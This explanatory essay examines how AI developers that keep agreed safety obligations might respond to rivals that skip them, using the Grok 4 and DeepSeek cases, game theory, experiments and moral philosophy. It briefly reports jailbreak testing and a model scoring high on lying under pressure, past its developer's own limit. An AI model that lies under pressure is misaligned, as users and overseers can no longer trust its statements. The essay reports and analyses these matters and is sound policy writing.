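# How compliant firms should respond to rivals who skip agreed safety obligations

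## What safety duties do AI developers share, and what counts as skipping one?

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have promised governments and the public that they will test new models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of those promises into law. Keeping the promises costs money and delays products, and a company that keeps them may be competing with companies that don't.

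Suppose two frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability available) have both promised to test each new model for the ability to help build biological weapons. One spends weeks on the tests, and the other launches without them. The compliant firm can respond in four ways. It can absorb the extra cost, and perhaps take further precautions to offset the risk its rival has added. It can lower its own standard. It can act against the rival without government help, through public criticism, contract terms or an industry body. Or it can ask a government to enforce the duty on every firm bound by it.

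A firm has grounds to act against a rival, or to call in the government, only if the rival has skipped an agreed safety obligation, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has.

### What the duties involve

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, reports a fairly typical set. xAI staff gave the model thousands of harmful requests in six languages and used a second model to count how often Grok 4 answered when it should have refused. They repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Then they switched off the model's protections to measure what it could do without them. The consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71% on the text questions of a virology test where human experts score 22.1%. The version for software developers solved 43% of 40 hacking exercises.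 Because of the biology result, xAI added filters for requests about the critical steps in making biological weapons, and it did the same for chemical weapons.

Filters like these are one kind of safeguard, meaning a measure that limits the harm a model can do. Security against theft is another, because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run the model with the filters removed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the security promise that firms made in 2023 into three parts: defending the weights against intruders, watching for insiders who might steal them, and limiting access to the staff who need it.

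Delay is the easiest cost to quantify. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This need not delay sales by a full month, since the developer can run its own tests in the same weeks. But if a model is already finished and would bring in $10 million a day (an invented figure), holding it back for 30 days postpones $300 million of revenue, and some of that is lost if a rival with a comparable model signs up the customers first.

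Staffing costs depend on the test. A question set runs mostly automatically once specialists have written it. A human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to do harm, needs participants, supervisors and perhaps a laboratory. Security costs are harder to see from outside because firms rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute notes in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). These costs continue after launch for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

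### Who can hold a firm to them

Joint pledges carry no penalties of their own. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), letting outsiders do the same, securing model weights and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies complied. The July 2023 pledge covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, but when eight companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A firm that trails the leaders could release untested models under the July wording without breaking the pledge, whereas the September wording commits it to testing each model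 that surpasses its previous best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers, this time including xAI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised, among other things, to disclose what their models can do and which uses are inappropriate, and to be open about how they assessed the risks, as the journalist Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

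The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord added no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two of them could run quite different tests and both comply. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in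 place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A signatory without an auditor has not skipped that duty unless the 31 December deadline has passed.

Some of the agreed terms are secret. In August 2026, leading developers and the US government agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept the text private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to publish it. Until he does, only the government and the participating firms can know whether a firm has failed to meet the terms.

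A developer's own safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. Its managers and board enforce the policy, and they can also rewrite it. Industry bodies could do more, since members can agree on rules and expel a company that breaks them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. But the technical reports it has issued, meant partly to help firms keep their voluntary commitments, are closer to guidance than to rules. Expulsion also can't deter a company that never joined, and xAI had not joined by the end of 2024.

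Statutory duties are the only ones here that a public authority can enforce with fines. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the EU has its AI Act. A duty can belong to several of these categories. For example, xAI (2025) says its current framework complies with California's law, which requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. A company in that position may also break the law by ignoring its own policy.

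### Four things that look like skipping

An agreed obligation is a duty that a firm has accepted by pledge, published policy or contract, or that the law imposes on it. A firm skips an obligation when the obligation covers its model and the firm has not met it by the time it is due. A competitor that does this is a non-compliant rival. Several other kinds of conduct look much the same to outsiders.

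A firm may never have accepted the duty it appears to skip. xAI did not join the 2023 White House pledge, so nobody can fairly accuse it of breaking that pledge. Its conduct might still be reckless, but critics have no promise to enforce. They have to persuade the firm to make one or ask legislators to impose the duty.

A firm that appears to have skipped a duty may instead have changed it openly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger limits, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do. Members of the institute's review panel accused them of moving the goalposts. That criticism may well be right, but a firm that announces a change before acting on it gives everyone else a chance to respond, which a firm that quietly ignores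 its published policy does not. A revision that appears after the release it excuses should therefore count as a skip.

Disputes over wording are harder. Firms and critics can read the same sentence differently in good faith, as OpenAI and a watchdog group may have done in 2026 over what OpenAI's framework required before the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The White House pledge uses phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams" without making clear how much power is enough. When two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently judged the same companies against the same criteria, they agreed 75.6% of the time. They were careful readers with no stake in the answer, so a competitor's reading deserves some caution.

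Lastly, a firm may do the work and publish nothing. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, signatories of the 2023 pledge never promised to show evidence, and they have a decent reason not to for security, since a detailed account of the defences helps an attacker. A firm that publishes nothing about its tests may still have kept a promise to test, but it has broken any promise to report them.

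### Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3.2

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the evening covered in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later it had still not released a system card, the report on tests and risks that leading developers customarily publish with a model. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that competition was not the point. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was "false" to claim the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities; Al-Sibai collected the exchange in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Hendrycks gave no results.

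xAI reported the results in a card dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It is unclear from the card when xAI ran the tests. The company wrote that it was reporting on the versions "now available to our customers", and it described its filters and instructions to the model as they stood at the time of writing. A month later, in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI stated that it had evaluated that model "Prior to release". The absence of that phrase from the earlier card suggests that xAI may not have run the earlier tests before launch, though the omission could also be an accident of drafting.

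Of the two charges against xAI, failure to disclose is much better founded than failure to test. The claim that it did not test Grok 4 before launch remains unproven, and one person with inside knowledge denied it. But xAI had promised at Seoul to be open about capabilities and risk assessments, and customers used the model for six weeks before the company published a report. xAI could answer that it did report, only late. That would be hard to refute, because the pledge set no deadline for reports, and OpenAI and Google had also released models before the accompanying cards. Marks acknowledged this, but argued that those two companies had at least done the testing and written it up.

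A clearer breach followed soon afterwards, and it came to light because xAI published its numbers. The company had set itself a limit of 50% on a measure of how often a model lies under pressure. Grok 4 scored 43%. Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose release xAI announced a week after publishing the limit, scored 71.9%, as a critic pointed out in the LessWrong essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI's defence was that people would use the model for coding and that it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. Perhaps so, but the company offered this as a reason why the result did not matter, without acknowledging that it had crossed its own line. There is an awkward incentive here: had xAI kept the figure to itself, nobody outside could have shown a breach. (It has gone on publishing cards all the same, including xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).)

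The accusation of skipping is weaker still against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2025 it released its v3.2 model with open weights, which anyone could download. The model card did not mention safety tests before release. *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in the newsletter Transformer, criticised the company harshly for this but granted that it might have run tests without disclosing them. Its argument for testing is good, because users can easily strip the protections from an open-weight model and the developer cannot recall it once a danger is discovered. According to the article, v3.2 itself was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

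None of that shows that DeepSeek broke a promise. The company is not one of the 16 that signed the White House pledge, and the Future of Life Institute found that it has published no safety framework. It could have a duty under other rules, such as China's, but an accuser would have to name it. On this evidence, a US competitor can accuse DeepSeek of being careless or secretive, but not yet of skipping an agreed duty.

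### Scoring whole companies

Two projects have tried to measure conduct across the industry. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments in the 2023 White House pledge into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point where they found sufficient evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten signatories.

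The differences in scores between questions are more informative than the ranking. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every type of risk named in the pledge. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be nearer the truth, because with three questions per company, eleven companies on zero and none above two out of three, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

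A zero in this study means that the scorers did not find sufficient public evidence of compliance, so a firm that scored zero may have skipped the duty or complied without publishing evidence. Some companies that scored zero on weight security largely do not develop models. The scores can also overstate compliance. Many companies got full marks for watermarking because they make no audio or images, and the scorers credited any constructive step even where a company's other conduct contradicted it.

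The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is broader. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June and survey responses from five of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew on the US school scale, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The table compares the results with those of the earlier study and includes the institute's separate grade for risk assessment, the area closest to the duty to test.

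| Company | White House pledge score, end of 2024 | Index grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | C (2.01) | C+ |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | not scored | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not scored | D− (0.87) | F |
| xAI | not scored | F (0.65) | D− |
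| DeepSeek | not scored | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | not scored | F (0.33) | F |

These grades measure companies against the experts' idea of good practice, regardless of what the companies have promised. A firm can fail the index without breaking any commitment, and it can lose marks for publicly revising a promise. The grades are therefore useful for judging how much risk a competitor adds, but they are poor evidence that it cheated. The institute also has to rely on official reports that it cannot verify.

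The index also does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little for the experts to judge. Weight protection was also the worst-scoring commitment in the White House study. Competitors would be unlikely to find out that a developer had skimped on this duty, at least until someone stole a model.

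## Why does one firm's skipping affect the rest, and who pays to stop it?

Even when firms can see that a rival has skipped a duty, they may do nothing about it, or start skipping it themselves. To see why, suppose four frontier developers of equal size share a duty to test their models before release, and the tests cost each firm $10 million. A firm that skips the tests saves that money, launches sooner, and takes $4 million in sales from each firm that complies. But an untested model may cause an accident, after which customers and legislators may turn against the whole industry. Each firm that skips imposes an expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) of $6 million on each of the four firms, including itself.

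Profits are measured relative to what firms earn when everyone complies. A firm that skips alone saves 10, takes 12 in sales from its three rivals and bears 6 of the expected loss, for a net gain of 16. Each rival loses 4 in sales and 6 in expected harm. The table shows the results as more firms skip.

| Firms that skip | Result for each complier | Result for each skipper | Total for the four firms |
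|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | 16 | −14 |
| 2 | −20 | 6 | −28 |
| 3 | −30 | −4 | −42 |
| 4 | none | −14 | −56 |

If a firm's three rivals all comply, it gets 0 by complying or 16 by skipping. If one rival skips, it gets −10 by complying or 6 by skipping. If all three skip, it gets −30 by complying or −14 by skipping. Skipping leaves it 16 better off in each case, so a firm that cares only about its own profit will skip whatever it expects the others to do. When all four firms reason this way, each gets −14, although each would have got 0 if all had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The skippers are free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit (here, the public's trust in the industry) without contributing to it.

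Each skip leaves the group worse off because it saves 10 but creates an expected loss of 24 across the four firms. Lost sales don't add to the group's loss, since what one firm loses another gains. The figure of 24 leaves out anyone outside the industry whom an accident might injure, so the table understates the damage.

### How one skip leads to another

In this example, a rival's skip leaves a complier 10 worse off but gives it no new reason to skip, because it would gain 16 by skipping whatever its rival did. If real firms behaved like that, the duty would collapse at once, without any firm having to skip first. In practice, some firms do keep promises they would gain by breaking, at least for a while, and whether they continue may depend on what their rivals do.

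A race for a single prize gives firms a reason to react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly from 0 to μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

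Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, which matters to the team in the cases where it would have won anyway, or one in *n* with *n* equally placed teams. The teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With four teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. Reducing the number of teams to two, or halving the enmity among the four, would lower that risk to 50%.

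In this case, the risk rises from 75% to 80% when all the teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader can see how closely the runner-up is following and cuts its precautions to stay in front. This result concerns information about capability, so it is not an argument against checking whether a rival has run its safety tests. But safety results and capability information are often disclosed together. A model card like the one for Grok 4 gives competitors both.

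Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with a single winner and a single finish, in which teams cannot make agreements or punish one another. These assumptions poorly describe a market where several developers sell comparable models side by side, though they may better describe the future some of those developers expect.

People in a laboratory race seem to copy each other's risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 participants online and had them play in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately (2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent). After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100.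 However, the winner could still lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players in the 90% version took no fewer risks than players in the 60% version, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, a player who had played Safe and was level in the race had roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of playing Unsafe next if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead was associated with less risk-taking after both players had chosen Safe, but this was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant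 in the other (p = 0.113).

Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causes. The players were also individuals risking their own winnings, whereas a company's board can deliberate for weeks and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Still, players responded to their opponent even though Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, just as skipping does in the four-firm example. So it is plausible that a visible skip would weaken other firms' compliance even if it left their incentives unchanged.

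The threat of copying can also deter firms from skipping. Suppose the four firms face the same choice every year, and each will stop complying for good once any of them skips. The first skipper then gains 16 in one year and loses 14 in every year after that, so it does better to comply if it values next year's money at more than about 53% of this year's. The threat works only if rivals notice the skip quickly, which they may not when the duty is to protect model weights. If they carry out the threat, none of the four firms will test.

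### Who pays for enforcement

The other firms could try to have the duty enforced instead of copying the skipper. Suppose one firm skips and the three that comply lose 10 each. A campaign for enforcement, which might mean collecting evidence, hiring lawyers and persuading officials, costs 12 and has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring the skipper back into compliance and restore each complier's 10, so the campaign is worth 5 to each complier and 15 to the three together. They would gain 3 by running it jointly, but no firm will spend 12 on its own for a benefit of 5.

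Campaigning for enforcement creates a second free-rider problem. Once the government enforces the duty, every compliant firm benefits, whether or not it helped pay for the campaign. Leaving others to pay for the enforcement that stops free-riding is called second-order free-riding, and a firm can do it while keeping all its own safety promises.

The three compliant firms could agree to split the cost of the campaign. Each would pay 4 for something worth 5, and with these numbers a contract might well hold, because if one firm refused to join, the other two would have to pay 6 each. They would then drop the campaign, and the firm that refused would gain nothing. But this depends on the campaign needing all three firms. If it cost 9, any two could pay 4.5 each and still come out ahead, so each firm would prefer to let the other two pay. Contracts are also easier to write about money than about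 the other things a campaign needs, such as an executive's willingness to criticise a rival in front of legislators.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group can do without such a contract if one member's own share of the benefit is larger than the whole cost, because that member will then pay for everything. A single complier would pay 12 for a half chance of enforcement only if it were losing more than 24 to the skipper. None of the four equal firms is losing that much, but a developer with several times its rivals' sales could be. Olson also noticed that the smaller members then have little reason to contribute, so the large one carries a disproportionate share of the cost and buys only as much of the shared good as suits itself. A dominant developer that pays for enforcement may therefore pursue the rival that takes most of its customers,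 which may not be the one creating the most danger.

A larger group can raise enough money more easily, but its members can also avoid contributing more easily. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. If 12 firms shared a duty and each of the others lost 10 when one skipped it, the same campaign would be worth 55 to the 11 compliers. Any three of them could fund it at a profit, so each of the 11 could hope to be one of the eight that pay nothing.

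The skipper, by contrast, decides alone whether to fight the campaign and keeps the whole benefit of blocking it. Enforcement would cost it 16, so a 50% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of 8, and the skipper would spend up to that much to block the campaign. Success is worth 30 to the three compliers together and the campaign costs 12, so it isn't worth running, even jointly, once the chance of success falls below 40%. If the compliers expect the skipper to push the chance that low, they may never start.

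Of the 30 that the compliers would recover through enforcement, 16 would come from the skipper, so enforcement is worth only 14 to the four firms together. A 50% chance of gaining 14 is worth 7, which is less than the campaign costs. A campaign can therefore profit its backers but lose money for the industry as a whole. The case for it has to rest on harm to people outside the industry or on the danger that the other three firms will start skipping too.

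If the other firms would follow the first in skipping, all four would then gain from a rule that binds everyone, because it would lift each firm from −14 to 0. The first skipper would want that rule as much as the rest. It would firmly oppose enforcement only while the others still complied, which suggests that firms will find it easier to agree on penalties before anyone knows who will break the rules.

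### What people pay for in experiments

Laboratory subjects often pay to punish free-riders even when most of the benefit goes to others, which the usual assumptions of self-interest don't predict. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), argued that people who realise voluntary cooperation won't last will pay for a system of penalties instead of just cooperating and hoping others do too. His experiment with 48 groups of four, whose members could put money into a punishment fund, supported this.

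*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes an experiment in which people could punish each other directly. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or invest them in a shared project. Each token invested paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group gained 0.6 tokens and the investor lost 0.6. Subjects played ten rounds under these rules. In another ten, they saw what everyone had contributed and could then pay to assign penalty points, each of which reduced another member's earnings by 10%.

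When subjects could not punish each other, between 53% and 75% of them contributed nothing in the last round. When they could, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the tokens, and in groups whose membership stayed the same, 82.5% of subjects contributed everything in the final round. People also punished free-riders when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round, even though they were very unlikely to meet the same free-rider again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger.

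A company is unlikely to act on that kind of anger, since its managers have to justify the expense to shareholders. Punishment was also cheaper in the laboratory. When the other three members contributed everything, a free-rider earned 44 tokens, and a fellow member could spend 4 tokens to take away 13.2 of them. In the four-firm example, spending 12 gives only a half chance of taking 16 from the skipper. And Fehr and Gächter's subjects knew exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas developers don't know exactly what their rivals do about security.

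Campaigning for government enforcement is more like paying for a police force than punishing a rival yourself. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested both options. In groups of five, each player could sit out a round for a guaranteed €0.40 or join a shared project and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the money among those who had joined. Before learning who had contributed, players could pay €0.50 for "police", and every non-contributor then lost €1 for each player who had paid. Or players could wait to see the contributions, then pay €0.50 for each €1 fine they chose to impose themselves.

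For the first ten rounds of the main game, the fines fell only on people who contributed nothing to the project. In the eight groups where players could either pay for the police or punish others privately, few did either. For the next 15 rounds, the fines also fell on people who contributed but did not pay for punishment, and support for the police then rose sharply. In the last ten rounds, a majority of players paid for the police 87.5% of the time on average, and private punishment almost disappeared.

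Extending the fines brought stability but cut average earnings by about a third in the groups that had only the police option, because players kept paying for police when there was nobody left to punish. That figure doesn't carry over to other settings, since Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police costly to test whether people would choose a stable arrangement over a profitable one.

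The shared enforcer depended on penalties for people who refused to fund it, and that problem does carry over. Governments have solved part of it with taxes. A compliant developer doesn't have to keep a regulator funded, but someone still has to get the law passed and bring evidence to the regulator, and nobody fines a firm for leaving that to others. People are also reluctant to impose such fines. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* that subjects usually punish free-riders but not those who cooperate and leave the punishing to others. An industry body would probably meet the same reluctance if it tried to discipline a member for failing to report a rival.

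Giving one person the job of punishing may avoid some of the waste. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* reports an experiment in which a single designated punisher raised cooperation as much as letting every member punish, and groups with the single punisher earned more. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran report an experiment in which people's voluntary efforts could build a system of sanctions, much as a campaign might. Subjects kept up those efforts when the cost was low relative to the benefits of cooperation. The campaign in the four-firm example costs 80% of what it is worth to the compliers, which is high. If it cost less than 5, say because firms could file a complaint under an existing law instead of lobbying for a new one, any one complier would have reason to pay for it alone.

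### Promises with penalties attached

Developers might avoid the campaign by agreeing to penalties in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled this as a race between two developers for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in each round. An unsafe one avoids that cost and moves faster, at 1.5 times the speed in their main case, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

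How far private and joint interests conflict depends on the probability of that disaster. When the prize is much larger than all other payoffs, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if their speed relative to safe developers, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, is more than 1. At 1.5 times the safe speed, this is true for any risk below 33%. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any pressure. Between 33% and 78%, both would be better off safe, but unsafe development tends to prevail.

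Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Before two developers race, each can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment binds only if both agree. A developer that refuses can take risks without penalty. If a developer commits and then cheats, its partner can impose a sanction that slows both of them down.

At the lower risks in the dilemma range, the most successful strategy was to commit, keep the commitment, punish cheats and develop unsafely against anyone who refused to commit. Developing unsafely denies a refuser the advantage of racing against a safe opponent. At higher risks, developers that always played safe and never committed did best. Han and colleagues use the term "second-order free-riders" for developers that kept their commitments but never punished anyone. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as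 the cheat, some cheats survived. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation as a more effective sanction.

They also got similar results from a version in which an outside institution does the punishing. But that version leaves out the institution's cost, and the institution imposes sanctions automatically once a developer breaks a commitment. Nobody has to campaign for them, which removes the central problem in the four-firm example.

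Letting developers opt out is meant to protect useful risk-taking. The earlier *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) used the same race model to study sanctions and rewards without commitments. Han and colleagues object that sanctioning every unsafe developer also suppresses risk-taking below the 33% line, where taking risks leaves the developers better off. Their argument counts only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster in the model ruins only the developer that took the risk. If an accident would also hurt competitors and the public, a developer that openly refuses to commit does as much damage as one that commits and cheats.

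In this model, a firm like DeepSeek, which made no such pledge, would count as an honest risk-taker and face no sanction even if it skipped testing altogether. Penalties for broken promises can make a pledge more credible, but another rule has to cover firms that never made one.

The pattern of influence between developers also matters. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), the conflict and the need for regulation both shrink considerably when some participants have far more connections than others. This result also comes from simulations, and nobody can yet say how closely the AI industry resembles such a network.

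### When skipping stops paying

Skipping is profitable in the four-firm example because it wins customers and because rivals bear three-quarters of the expected accident loss. In other markets, one or both of these may not be true.

Even if launching early brought in no extra sales, a firm would still gain 4 by skipping, because it would save 10 and bear only 6 of the expected loss. To deter skipping, customers would have to move more than 4 worth of business away from the firm that skipped, and they would need to know which firm it was.

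Businesses that build products on an AI model have a better reason than most users to care about its safety, because its mistakes can cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can then pay for further safety training of their own before competing for customers. Each addition of training data reduces the cost of accidents by less than the one before.

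Competition among the agencies increases safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its work improves safety for every agency but bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. The agencies would be willing as a group to pay for more, but their separate negotiations don't produce that payment. Larger fines for accidents and minimum standards both raise safety spending in the model, although very strict standards could drive the provider out of the market.

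Frontier developers are in the position of the provider, which has the weaker incentive. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. This is a serious limitation here because a travel agency suffers directly when its chatbot gives bad advice, but has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger build a biological weapon. Customers are likely to reward reliability much more than the tests and protections against theft that developers have promised to governments. Tsoy's results are also purely theoretical, with no data on what customers will pay. They depend on there being one provider, similar agencies, and an AI model that cannot give any agency enough of an advantage to drive out the others.

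Liability works on the accident loss. If courts made each skipper bear the whole 24 that it now spreads over the four firms, skipping would save it 10, win it 12 in sales and cost it 24, for a loss of 2. The dilemma would be gone. Liability also deals with part of the second-order problem, because people who suffer harm have their own reason to sue and the compliant firms don't have to organise anything. (A fine could have the same effect if the skipper expected it to cost more than 16.)

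But a firm can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose the 24 comes from a 1% chance of an accident that costs 2,400, and the firm that skips the tests is worth 1,000. It can lose at most 1,000, so its expected loss is 10, and skipping is once again worth 12. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters. Plaintiffs would also have to show that the missing tests contributed to the harm, which may be hard if the developer kept no record of what it left out.

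If people blame an accident only on the firm that skipped its tests, most of the loss falls on that firm, and firms that did their tests may even gain its customers. The example assumes instead that people conclude AI companies in general can't be trusted, so the compliant firms lose too. Outsiders need evidence to tell which firm was at fault, and much of it comes from the firms themselves. Critics used xAI's own figures against it, which gives other developers a reason to publish less unless the law requires them to report such results.

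## Must a compliant firm make up for what a rival fails to do?

Two children are drowning in a pond, and two adults are standing on the bank. Either adult could easily save both children, but the fair arrangement is for each to save one. One adult walks away. The other pulls out a child and then has to decide whether to go back for the second.

Most people think she must. Philosophers call this taking up the slack, which means doing more than one's fair share because others do less than theirs. The case is a variation on one that Peter Singer published in 1972 to argue that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor. A developer that tests its models while a rival doesn't is in a somewhat similar position, because it has done its part but people are still in danger.

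On the simplest view, it doesn't matter why the second child has no rescuer. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, compare helpers who leave with helpers who can't reach the water because a tree has fallen. If the last adult must rescue everyone she can when a tree blocks the others, it is hard to see why she may stop when they have gone home.

### Is it fair to ask for more?

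Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that the duty to help others belongs collectively to everyone in a position to help. Each person owes the share they would owe if everyone else complied, and others' failure to comply can't increase it. Murphy is arguing against utilitarianism, which requires people who comply to give more as others give less.

Commentators disagree about whether Murphy's view requires the remaining adult to save the second child. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, takes Murphy to hold that the adult has no such duty, a view Horton finds very hard to believe. Kugelberg and Stemplowska report that Murphy may exempt some special emergencies, but not recurring ones. Developers release new models every few months, so a rival that keeps skipping tests looks more like a recurring emergency than a single one.

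Murphy's principle has a problem even outside emergencies. Suppose one adult saves both children, without sacrificing anything, before the other has moved. The second adult no longer has a duty to save a child. So a person's share can shrink when others do more, and Murphy needs a reason why it can't grow when others do less. He would also have to say when the shares become fixed, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue that any choice is arbitrary when potential helpers arrive at different times.

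Horton thinks Murphy is right that it is unfair to ask people to do more because others won't do their part, but wrong to treat that unfairness as always decisive. If the second rescue would only get the adult's clothes wet, the adult's complaint of unfairness is weak and a child's life easily outweighs it. The complaint grows stronger as the extra burden increases, and at some point it may be decisive. This view seems to fit companies better, since their extra burden could be anything from a few days of staff time to a large part of a year's profit.

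In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), David Miller limits the duty more on grounds of responsibility. His examples include countries that share out fishing quotas and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. If some countries exceed their quotas, the fault is theirs, and Miller denies that justice requires the others to fish less than they agreed. The others may still have a humanitarian duty to help people in desperate need, but nobody may force them to carry it out. Applied to AI, Miller's argument would let a government make a rival run its tests, but not make a compliant developer pay for damage those tests might have prevented.

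Blaming the right person doesn't settle what the victim needs. Kugelberg and Stemplowska imagine ten people with rabies. Five caught it from a sick dog by chance, and someone deliberately infected the other five. All ten deserve an equal chance of treatment. It would be strange for a hospital to put the second group last because somebody else was responsible for their condition.

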